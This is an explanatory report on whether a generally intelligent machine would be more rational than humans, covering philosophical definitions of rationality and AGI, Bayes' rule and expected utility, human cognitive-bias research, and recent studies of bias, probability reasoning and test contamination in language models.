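# Rationality and artificial general intelligence: would a generally intelligent machine be more rational than humans?

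## What do "rational" and "generally intelligent" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system at least roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Rationality is believing and choosing as one should, which means following the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's aims. Nobody has a complete theory of intelligence that engineers could implement, so AI researchers have often aimed at rationality instead, as *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) describes. It is therefore natural to expect that a machine with human-level abilities would reason and decide at least as rationally as people do, and perhaps much more so, since people make well-documented mistakes in logic and probability. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines an argument that sufficiently capable machines will behave like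 ideal decision-makers. If that were so, people could predict some of the behavior of such machines before anyone had built one.

Whether a generally intelligent machine would be more rational than humans depends heavily on what "rational" and "generally intelligent" mean. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the research on rational machines and found no single definition of a rational agent. Definitions of AGI vary at least as much.

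### Rational action and rational belief

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs, and degrees of belief, that fit the evidence. A person can be rational in one sense but not the other. For example, someone who believes in astrology and wants above all to avoid an accident might cancel a flight because of a bad horoscope. No evidence supports the belief, but cancelling is the right choice given that belief and goal. Conversely, a student might know that passing Friday's exam will take several evenings of work, and want to pass more than to do anything else that week, yet spend every evening watching television. The student is instrumentally irrational despite having beliefs that fit the evidence.

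The phrase "given one's beliefs" matters in the definition because a person can act rationally on a false belief. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, adapt a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a person who wants a gin and tonic has a glass of petrol and believes it is gin and tonic. In one version, a barman has served the drink to order, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, the glass is in a car mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. In both versions, the person who drinks is taking the means to their end, as they see it, but only the person in the garage believes something against the evidence. Both would get a mouthful of petrol, so a bad result doesn't prove that someone was irrational, and a good result doesn't prove that they were rational, since people also get lucky.

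Useful false beliefs make it hard to treat epistemic rationality as a special case of instrumental rationality. The argument for treating it that way is that true beliefs usually help people achieve their goals, so believing on the evidence is a means to an end. Suppose, however, that a patient has a one-in-three chance of recovery and would cope better with the treatment if convinced that recovery was certain. The conviction would serve the patient's goals very well, but it would still be far stronger than the evidence allows.

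An instrumentalist can answer by counting only *cognitive* goals, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. A belief is then epistemically rational if it serves those goals, and the patient's comfort is irrelevant. Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) attacked this version, and a Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), sets out the argument step by step. On many questions, a given person has no goal of believing the truth. Kelly had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He also wanted *not* to learn the ending of a film he had not yet seen. But if someone who has seen the film tells him the ending, he has good reason to believe it. Evidence can therefore give a person reason to believe something even when believing it serves none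 of that person's goals.

The handout lists several ways out, with Kelly's likely answers. Perhaps everyone has the goal of truth on every question, but other goals sometimes outweigh it. That might explain the film, but it is hard to see what outweighs the truth about Humphrey's siblings. Perhaps trivial truths help one to reach important ones, though plainly not always. Or perhaps belief by its nature aims at truth, so that anyone who forms a belief takes on the aim. Kelly's reply is that a heart has the function of pumping blood, but it does not follow that everyone with a heart aims to have one that pumps blood. The instrumentalist could also judge beliefs by the goal of truth whether or not the believer has that goal. But this gives up the original claim, because what is instrumentally rational for a person depends on that person's actual goals. Other philosophers have since proposed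 that the relevant aims belong to the communities people live in. This would avoid the problem of the uninterested individual, but it would make one person's rationality depend on other people's goals.

Kelly concluded that good theoretical reasoning is a "hybrid virtue", sensitive to two very different kinds of reasons. This seems right, and it fits ordinary practice. Which questions are worth looking into depends on a person's goals, but what the person should believe about them depends on the evidence. A machine's success in pursuing goals and its accuracy in weighing evidence therefore need separate tests.

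### Two formal ideals

Philosophers and economists have made both kinds of rationality precise with the help of credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. For belief, the standard ideal is Bayes' rule. On learning a piece of evidence, one should take the old credence in a hypothesis, multiply it by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

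P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The equation is a theorem of probability theory, and the ideal is to adopt its result, P(H | E), as one's new credence in H after learning E.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that a coin has tails on both sides, and 0.8 that it is an ordinary fair coin. Two tosses come up tails. The probability of that result is 1 if the coin is two-tailed and 0.25 if it is fair. The overall probability of the evidence is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. The new credence that the coin is two-tailed is 0.2 × 1 / 0.4, or 0.5.

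For action, the standard ideal is to maximise expected utility. Bales introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), so the bet has an expected value of £3. Money is not all that people care about, however, and they seldom know the objective chances. The general theory therefore replaces pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces objective chances with the agent's credences. The expected utility of an act *a* is then:

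EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*), added up over all possible states of the world *s*

Here Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An ideally rational agent picks an act with the highest total. The formula rests on several axioms about preferences, and an agent that satisfies them all will act as if it were maximising expected utility. A machine can therefore fit the theory without calculating expected utilities internally, as long as it makes the same choices it would make if it did.

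Bales's bet on the suspicious coin shows how the two ideals work together, assuming for simplicity that utility is proportional to money. Before the two tosses, the credence in heads is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the bet gains £1.60 on average. After them, the credence is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the bet loses 50p on average. A person who ignored the tosses would still accept the bet, because they would correctly calculate its expected value from an outdated credence.

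### Fitting together and responding to reasons

Philosophers also distinguish structural from substantive rationality, and both kinds apply to beliefs as well as actions. Jonathan Way (2022), in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, writes that a person is structurally rational when their attitudes "fit together right", and substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), someone who stakes their life savings on a horse race need not be inconsistent in any way. The gamble is still substantively irrational, because there are strong reasons against it.

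Fogal and Worsnip use two deluded brothers to argue that there are two kinds of rationality. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he also believes, having tried several times, that he himself cannot fly. Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he *can* fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in that more of his beliefs go against the evidence, but more rational in that his beliefs are consistent with one another. Making both judgments requires two standards, one substantive and one structural. Both standards also apply to action. Talia's intention to count the blades of grass in her garden is substantively irrational, because counting them gives her no great pleasure and serves no other purpose. If she also knows that counting requires keeping track of the number so far, and cannot be bothered to keep track, she is structurally irrational too.

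Not everyone accepts that these are two separate kinds of rationality. Some philosophers reserve the word "rational" for structure alone, and hold that a person who responds badly to reasons has some other fault. Others try to explain structural failures as a by-product of substantive ones: if two attitudes clash, at least one of them must lack good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem case for this explanation. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a claim. It then permits a credence of either 0.4 or 0.39 in the claim's negation. A person who combines 0.61 with 0.4 has two permissible credences, yet they add up to more than 1. If evidence can ever be permissive in this way, substantive failures cannot explain every structural failure. Those who think that evidence always fixes a single correct credence will reject the example.

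For machines, the important point is that the formal ideals are mostly structural. Someone who began with a credence of 0.99 in the two-tailed coin, for no reason at all, could follow Bayes' rule just as faithfully as a person who began at 0.2. The expected utility formula likewise works with any consistent set of utilities, including Talia's enthusiasm for grass if she had any. The technical word for this kind of consistency is coherence: an agent's beliefs or preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain stated axioms together. Coherence does not make beliefs true or goals good. An argument that advanced machines will be coherent could therefore succeed completely and still leave open whether they would be reasonable. (Whether full rationality would also settle an agent's ultimate goals is a further dispute.)

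### General intelligence without a single faculty

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper. The computer scientist Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored. Despite its name, AGI can be defined without assuming that general intelligence is a single thing that people have and machines might acquire. Bales points out that "at least as cognitively capable as humans" makes sense even if the mind is just a collection of separate skills. Some comparisons will then be vague, but humans are still clearly more cognitively capable than chickens, whatever one thinks about general intelligence. Bales also relaxes the standard to abilities "even roughly comparable" to those of humans in creative, scientific, economic,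 political and military work, arguing that such systems would already take humanity into unknown territory.

Recent attempts to measure AGI also test many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten components, taken from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and gives each a tenth of the total score. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Later models are far stronger, but the example shows how uneven a capable system's abilities can be, and there is no obvious reason why rationality should be an exception.

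Critics have objected to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. This may well be a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters little to this report, which asks how machines compare with people.

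### When the answer follows from the definition

There is another tradition of defining intelligence, and on its terms the link with rationality is almost automatic. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for features that many existing definitions share, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is:

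Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes AIXI as converging to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. No one can run AIXI on a real computer, and the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real systems directly.

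Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the risks of advanced AI, uses "intelligence" in a similar way, to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If that is what the word means, a more intelligent machine is by definition more instrumentally rational. It must also have a fair amount of epistemic rationality, since an agent that predicts its surroundings badly will get little reward across a wide range of environments. But Legg and Hutter's score is a weighted sum, so an agent with a higher total than a human's could still do worse than a human in many particular environments.

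If intelligence means cognitive skill, as it does for Hendrycks and Burnell and their colleagues, it already includes parts of rationality. Hendrycks and colleagues test deduction, planning and knowledge of probability. Burnell and colleagues include "confidence calibration", the ability to estimate accurately how likely one's answer is to be right. A machine that matched people on every item would by definition match them on these parts of rationality. But it might not surpass them, and it might not use the skills it had. Plenty of people can work out that a lottery ticket loses money on average and still buy one. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from its "propensities", or what it tends to do, and they count willingness to take risks as a propensity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition Hendrycks and colleagues give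 does not state whether good performance on request is enough. A system could answer every test question about sunk costs correctly and still keep putting effort into a doomed project when it isn't being tested.

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his account, which distinguishes intelligence from the skill that benchmarks measure, because developers can raise skill with enough training data. This definition also leaves open whether a generally intelligent machine would be more rational than humans, since a system could learn new tasks very quickly and still be overconfident in its beliefs. One can answer that question without examining any machines only by using the goal-achievement definition.

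### More rational than whom?

"More rational than humans" also conflates three comparisons. A machine can be compared with a typical human, with the best human practice, or with an ideal such as Bayes' rule and expected utility. Imagine a test in which each participant makes the same twenty choices twice, in different wording. A typical adult reverses six of them, a trained analyst with a notebook and plenty of time reverses one, and a machine reverses three. On this test, the machine is more rational than most people but less rational than people can be when they try, and it falls short of the ideal of zero reversals.

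Comparing a machine with a typical human requires deciding who is typical. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. This objection is sound for formal definitions, but a survey sample solves most of the practical problem. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and report where a system falls in the distribution. This distinguishes scoring above the median from scoring in the 99th percentile, without requiring anyone to decide which is the human level.

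The best human practice is a higher standard than even the 99th percentile of individuals. People who have to get decisions right keep records, use statistical tables, ask colleagues to look for mistakes, and take time before deciding. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people from their definition of AGI, so a machine could meet it and still make far worse decisions than a well-run hospital or insurance company. If the machine has a calculator and a search engine, the people it is compared with should have them too, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for all human baselines.

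An ideal provides a fixed standard. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of machine intelligence because an IQ score only places a person relative to a group, and the performance of machines changes constantly as technology advances. An ideal also prevents a long-standing confusion in AI research between building machines that think as people do and building machines that think as they ought to. A perfect imitation of a human reasoner would make human mistakes, so it would be no closer to the ideal than people are. But an ideal does not by itself rank agents that fall short of it. One forecaster's probabilities might always add up to exactly 1 but be wildly overconfident, while another's match the real frequencies closely but add up to 1.03. Deciding which forecaster is further from the ideal requires a judgement about which fault does more harm.

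## Does intelligence protect people or AI systems from errors of reasoning?

Since the 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began their work on human judgement, psychologists have collected problems that intelligent people get wrong. Many reveal a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from the standards of logic, probability or consistent choice. Intelligence protects people only partly, and much better against some errors than others. If the protection were reliable, it would be a good reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be free of such biases. The evidence on AI systems is harder to interpret, because their training data usually includes the famous problems.

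### Two problems that catch intelligent people

The best-known problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1, so 2*b* + 1 = 1.10, and the ball costs 5p. The arithmetic is easy, yet *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) points out that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer.

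Their other example involves a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection, but it also comes back positive for 5% of the people who don't have the virus. Someone picked at random tests positive. How likely is it that this person is infected? The most common answer is 95%. To see why it is wrong, imagine testing 1,000 people. The one infected person tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 others. Only 1 of the 51 people with positive results has the virus, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

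P(infected | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

People who answer 95% have ignored the base rate, meaning how common the virus was to begin with.

Stanovich and West trace the two mistakes to different causes. People who say 10p know enough arithmetic to find the right answer, but accept the first number that occurs to them without checking it. People who say 95% may think hard and still fail, because they never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result. A machine might have all the relevant knowledge and still make the first mistake, by accepting an answer without checking it.

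### How closely intelligence and rationality go together

IQ tests contain nothing like either problem, so researchers have to give the same people both kinds of test to find out whether a high IQ protects against such errors. According to Stanovich and West, scores on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two scores have in common, which is only 4% to 12%. For myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own opinions, the correlation with intelligence among university students is close to zero.

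The apparent benefit of intelligence also depends on the design of the experiment. Framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, are largely independent of intelligence if each participant sees only one wording. An intelligent person is presumably more likely to notice that two wordings describe the same options, but has to see both to do so, and most everyday decisions come in only one wording.

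These correlations may understate the real relationship, because university students differ less in intelligence than the general population does and a test with few questions gives noisy scores. Stanovich and West reply that correcting for both problems still leaves room for large gaps between a person's intelligence and rationality.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tackled both problems. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, recruited from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had never been to college. Each participant took ten tests of cognitive ability, such as completing visual patterns, remembering letters while solving equations, and ignoring distracting arrows. They also took four tests of rationality:

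- In the conjunction test, participants read a description of a person, such as a stereotypical feminist named Linda. They then decided whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.
- In the card selection test, participants saw four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7. They had to choose the two that would show whether every card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people turn over the 4, which cannot break it. On average, participants solved fewer than one of ten such problems.
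- A base-rate test with stereotypes gave the makeup of a group, such as 996 women and 4 men, and then a description of a randomly chosen member that fitted the minority.
- A base-rate test with diagnoses used problems like the one about the virus.

The researchers then estimated latent variables, which capture what a set of tests has in common and leave out the random error in each. The latent variables for intelligence and rationality correlated at .54, so they shared about 29% of their variation. A statistical model that treated them as a single ability fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence.

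However, the "rationality" that Burgoyne and colleagues measured was mostly skill with probabilities, as it explained 74% of the variation on the conjunction test but only 11% on the card test. They also dropped the diagnosis problems from the analysis, because people who did better on the other tests gave answers to these problems that were further from the correct ones. Stanovich and West found the same thing in 1998. This may be because the questions were confusing, since some left out the rate of false positives.

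The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The correlations of .20 to .35 come from individual tasks, while total scores over many tasks usually correlate more strongly with intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues report that an early composite score by Stanovich and West correlated at .53 with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. A later assessment by Stanovich's group, with 20 subtests, correlated at .695 with a short test of verbal ability. More intelligent people therefore make clearly fewer of these errors overall. But intelligence only weakly predicts whether a person will make any particular error, and it barely predicts whether they will favour their own side.

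Part of the remaining gap may be due to inclination. Solving the bat-and-ball problem requires people to suppress an answer that comes to mind automatically, and someone who could do this might not bother. Burgoyne and colleagues found that the ability to control attention accounted for part of the link between rationality and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Controlling for attention reduced the correlation from .56 to .32. They did not measure how inclined people were to think carefully, but in an earlier study they cite, such inclinations explained only a further 3% of the differences in rationality after accounting for SAT scores.

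### Are they really errors?

All of these studies rely on the psychologists' answers being correct. The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational, because standards of good reasoning rest on people's considered intuitions. If most people keep rejecting the "right" answer, perhaps the experimenters have applied the wrong standard. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many supposed biases are sensible habits in the environments where people live, and look foolish only in artificial puzzles.

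Some evidence supports each objection. In daily life, people learn about risks mostly from individual cases and seldom from percentages. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people neglect base rates less when a problem uses counts, such as "1 in 1,000" and "50 of the 999 others". *CogBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites this result and a similar one for the models. The card test is also much easier with a familiar rule. When Stanovich and West asked participants to imagine being a police officer enforcing the drinking age in a bar, far more turned over the right cards.

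Some test questions also have doubtful official answers. Burgoyne and colleagues discuss one about a man called Kurt, who is single, works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. Participants had to say whether he lived in a condo or a farmhouse. In the group he came from, farmhouse dwellers outnumbered condo dwellers by about 332 to 1, so the official answer was the farmhouse. But suppose a participant thinks the description is 300 times more likely to fit a condo dweller than a farmhouse dweller. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios, so the odds of a condo are 300/332, or nearly even. A participant who answered "condo" might have neglected the base rate, or might have taken it into account and given the description slightly more weight, and the score would be the same either way.

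Still, the objections do not excuse most of the errors. The virus problem is easier when it is stated in counts, but the answer is 2% in either format, and a doctor who tells a patient 95% has given false information. Nobody defends 10p for the ball after checking the sum. If the standards were wrong, it would also be odd for more intelligent people to meet them more often, as they did on three of the four tests in Burgoyne's study. They did worse on the fourth, but its questions turned out to have problems. The errors also seem to have consequences outside the laboratory. In earlier research that Burgoyne and colleagues describe, people who scored poorly on tests of decision-making had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Cohen and Gigerenzer do give good reasons to examine each question before trusting the score, whether the participant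 is a person or a machine.

### Did language models outgrow human errors?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote, so they could easily pick up human errors. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, identify three sources of bias in these models. The text reflects people's mistakes. The models' architecture can make the order of information matter when it shouldn't. Developers also train the models on the ratings of human judges, who have their own biases.

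In 2023, it looked as though better models would stop making these errors. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave a range of models 150 new problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. In one of the problems, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The smallest and oldest models mostly produced nonsense. Larger ones made the mistakes that people make, and a late version of GPT-3 answered $160 for the rice cooker, where the correct answer is $80. That model got 10.5% of the 200 questions right. ChatGPT, its direct successor, got 79.5%, and GPT-4 got 97%.

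GPT-3 failed even though it could do basic arithmetic and, when the researchers checked, had the facts it needed to spot every false assumption. Growing ability had first produced human-like errors and then removed them. The published version of the study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), added that the ChatGPT models stayed accurate even when they could not write out their reasoning.

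Later studies found a more mixed pattern. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that most of the models' wrong answers did not match the typical human mistake. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat the human participants on the card selection test in all but one condition, but when judging how common certain words are, they often showed a human-like bias towards examples that come to mind easily.

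### Does more thinking remove bias?

In people, careful thought can override a quick wrong answer. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, might be expected to benefit in the same way. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Besides framing, they covered:

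- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself
- loss aversion, in which losses count for more than equal gains
- escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent
- availability, in which vivid or memorable cases seem more likely
- confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe

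Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the models answered by choosing a point on a scale. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 11, a model that averages 4 on the neutral version and 6 on the other has a score of 2/10, or 0.2. The score is positive if the model's answers shifted in the direction people usually err, and negative if they shifted the opposite way.

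Kraishan gave the scenarios to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. None was among the strongest available by the time of the study. The study compared each reasoning model with either a sibling model that didn't reason or the same model with its thinking turned off. The reasoning models' thinking was limited to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

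The reasoning models were no less biased. Ignoring the direction of bias, their scores averaged 0.031 higher than those of their comparisons, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Since the interval includes zero, the study gives no good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse, but it does make a large improvement on these scenarios unlikely. Bias also did not reliably fall as the models thought for longer.

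However, the models often did not use all the thinking they were allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and Claude never averaged more than 620. The DeepSeek and Qwen models went over the lowest limit in more than half of their answers, and averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens whatever the limit. The study therefore compares no thinking with some thinking fairly well, but provides little evidence about very long deliberation.

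More surprisingly, the scores for framing, loss aversion, escalation and confirmation bias were negative in all seven models, meaning that the models moved in the opposite direction from the typical human error. For framing, the average was −0.336, or more than three points on an 11-point scale. The other three reversals were not statistically reliable with only five scenarios each. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Someone who looked only for human errors would think a model was immune to framing when its answers in fact depended heavily on the wording.

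But some of these reversals may be sound choices that the study counts as bias. Kraishan notes that an agent that simply maximised expected money would get a negative score for loss aversion on these scenarios.

Anchoring was the exception, with an average score of +0.163. Irrelevant numbers shifted every model's estimates in the same direction as they shift people's. More thinking did not reduce the effect. Asking the models to repeat every number in the problem before answering lowered the score in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, but this too fell just short of statistical significance.

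A low bias score would not by itself mean good judgement. A system that always chose the middle of the scale would score a perfect zero in this experiment but be useless for making decisions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### Economic choices and dice

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well language models reason with probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They used sixteen classic questions from psychology and economics, ten about beliefs and six about preferences. Each model answered every question 100 times.

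Newer and larger models were more rational on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did so for two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so for eight each, and Llama 3 70B for five.

On preferences, the trend was the opposite. In one question, a person has received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In another, the person has received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did the same. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions,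 while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models imitate human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the correct answers about probability. They did not test either idea. Their scoring also deserves some caution, because it counts only the safe choice in both cases as rational, even though a model that gambled in both would be just as consistent.

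The researchers also tried to correct the models. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about 4% on questions about preferences and 3% on questions about beliefs. On three questions about risk, giving the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described reduced rational answers by about 29%. Describing the biases to these models evidently did not prevent them.

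*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested much newer models, using one model family from each of eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without explicit reasoning. The models got 96% on 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook. They averaged 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, most of which needed only elementary probability. The best model on these problems, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, got 84%.

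Models from 2024 do very well on questions about belief, while far more capable models from 2026 struggle with elementary probability. Progress in AI should produce the opposite result, so the more likely explanation is the difference in the questions. Bini and colleagues kept the original wording of famous experiments, while Avena and colleagues rewrote theirs so that the models would not recognise them. The newer models did almost perfectly on most of the well-known paradoxes in their usual form, but performance fell by more than 20% on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the same paradoxes with a different story.

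Explicit reasoning helped considerably on the misleading dice problems but made no difference to the biases in Kraishan's scenarios. The tasks themselves could explain this, since a model can calculate and check the answer to a probability problem, whereas a manager's estimate or choice often has no such answer. But reasoning gave no clear protection against bad advice. When the researchers added a wrong answer to the problem, with an explanation generated by another model, average accuracy fell by 34% relative to its earlier level.

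Neither study shows whether the models are more rational than people. Avena and colleagues report no human scores on their problems. They chose problems on which intuition tends to fail, so a typical adult might well score below 59%. Bini and colleagues compare the models with the most common human answers in earlier experiments, so a model can count as more rational than the majority even if it reasons no better than a careful person.

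### When the answers are in the training data

The bat-and-ball problem and the virus problem appear with their answers in Stanovich and West's article, which is free online, and in many textbooks and blog posts. A language model that answers 5p to the bat-and-ball problem may have worked it out, or its training data may have included the answer thousands of times. Researchers call the presence of test answers in training data contamination, and it affects far more than bias tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on exam questions in their original wording, in paraphrase, and in a form that referred to the subject only indirectly. Most of the models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. Average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points between the original and indirect forms in both law and ethics.

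People may also have seen test questions before, though on a smaller scale than language models. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) used a four-question test of cognitive reflection, asked participants which questions they had seen before, and subtracted 0.167 points from their total for each familiar one. Researchers can't trust a language model's answer about which questions it has seen, and they have no similar correction for a model trained on most of the internet.

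One of the disguised problems in the dice study shows what can go wrong. In the original, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times out of three. In the version by Avena and colleagues, one door hides a car and the other two hide sheep, and the contestant wants a particular sheep that belongs to a billionaire. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors to reveal a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

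Suppose a contestant plays six games and picks the door hiding each prize twice. When the contestant picks the billionaire's sheep, the host reveals the ordinary sheep both times. When the contestant picks the ordinary sheep, the host can only reveal the billionaire's. When the contestant picks the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep once. The ordinary sheep is therefore revealed in three games, and staying with the first door wins the billionaire's sheep in two of them. Several models wrongly recommended switching, which is the correct answer to the famous Monty Hall problem.

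Success on a classic problem is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons well, because the system could have memorized the answer. Failure is more informative, since the system got the answer wrong even though it had the chance to learn it. GPT-4 and two of its rivals reversed their choice when given a different description of the same gamble, which is striking partly because Kahneman and Tversky's example is so well known.

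A new or disguised problem is better evidence, though imperfect. Avena and colleagues found that the stronger models sometimes recognised the original problem. Recognition can also be legitimate. A doctor who has taken a statistics course will recognise the virus problem as a case for Bayes' rule, and we would call that doctor more rational for it. A good test should show whether the system has learned a method or only an answer. It should include some versions with different numbers and others with the solution reversed, because a method still works after either change.

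A test can also do without an answer key by checking whether a system's responses are consistent with one another, as Kraishan did. Dutch-book tests check degrees of belief this way, by looking for sets of bets that would guarantee the system a loss, and axiom tests of choice check preferences. Memorising the answer to one question then helps little, because the other answers still have to be consistent with it.

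Lists of human biases may also be a poor guide to a machine's mistakes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 language models 258 experiments that people had already taken, mostly about everyday reasoning. In the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in average human responses, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Many of the questions had no right answer, so the study measures the models' similarity to people rather than their rationality. But if machines respond so differently from people, they probably also make mistakes that psychologists never had a reason to test for.

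## Must an agent that cannot be exploited maximise expected utility?

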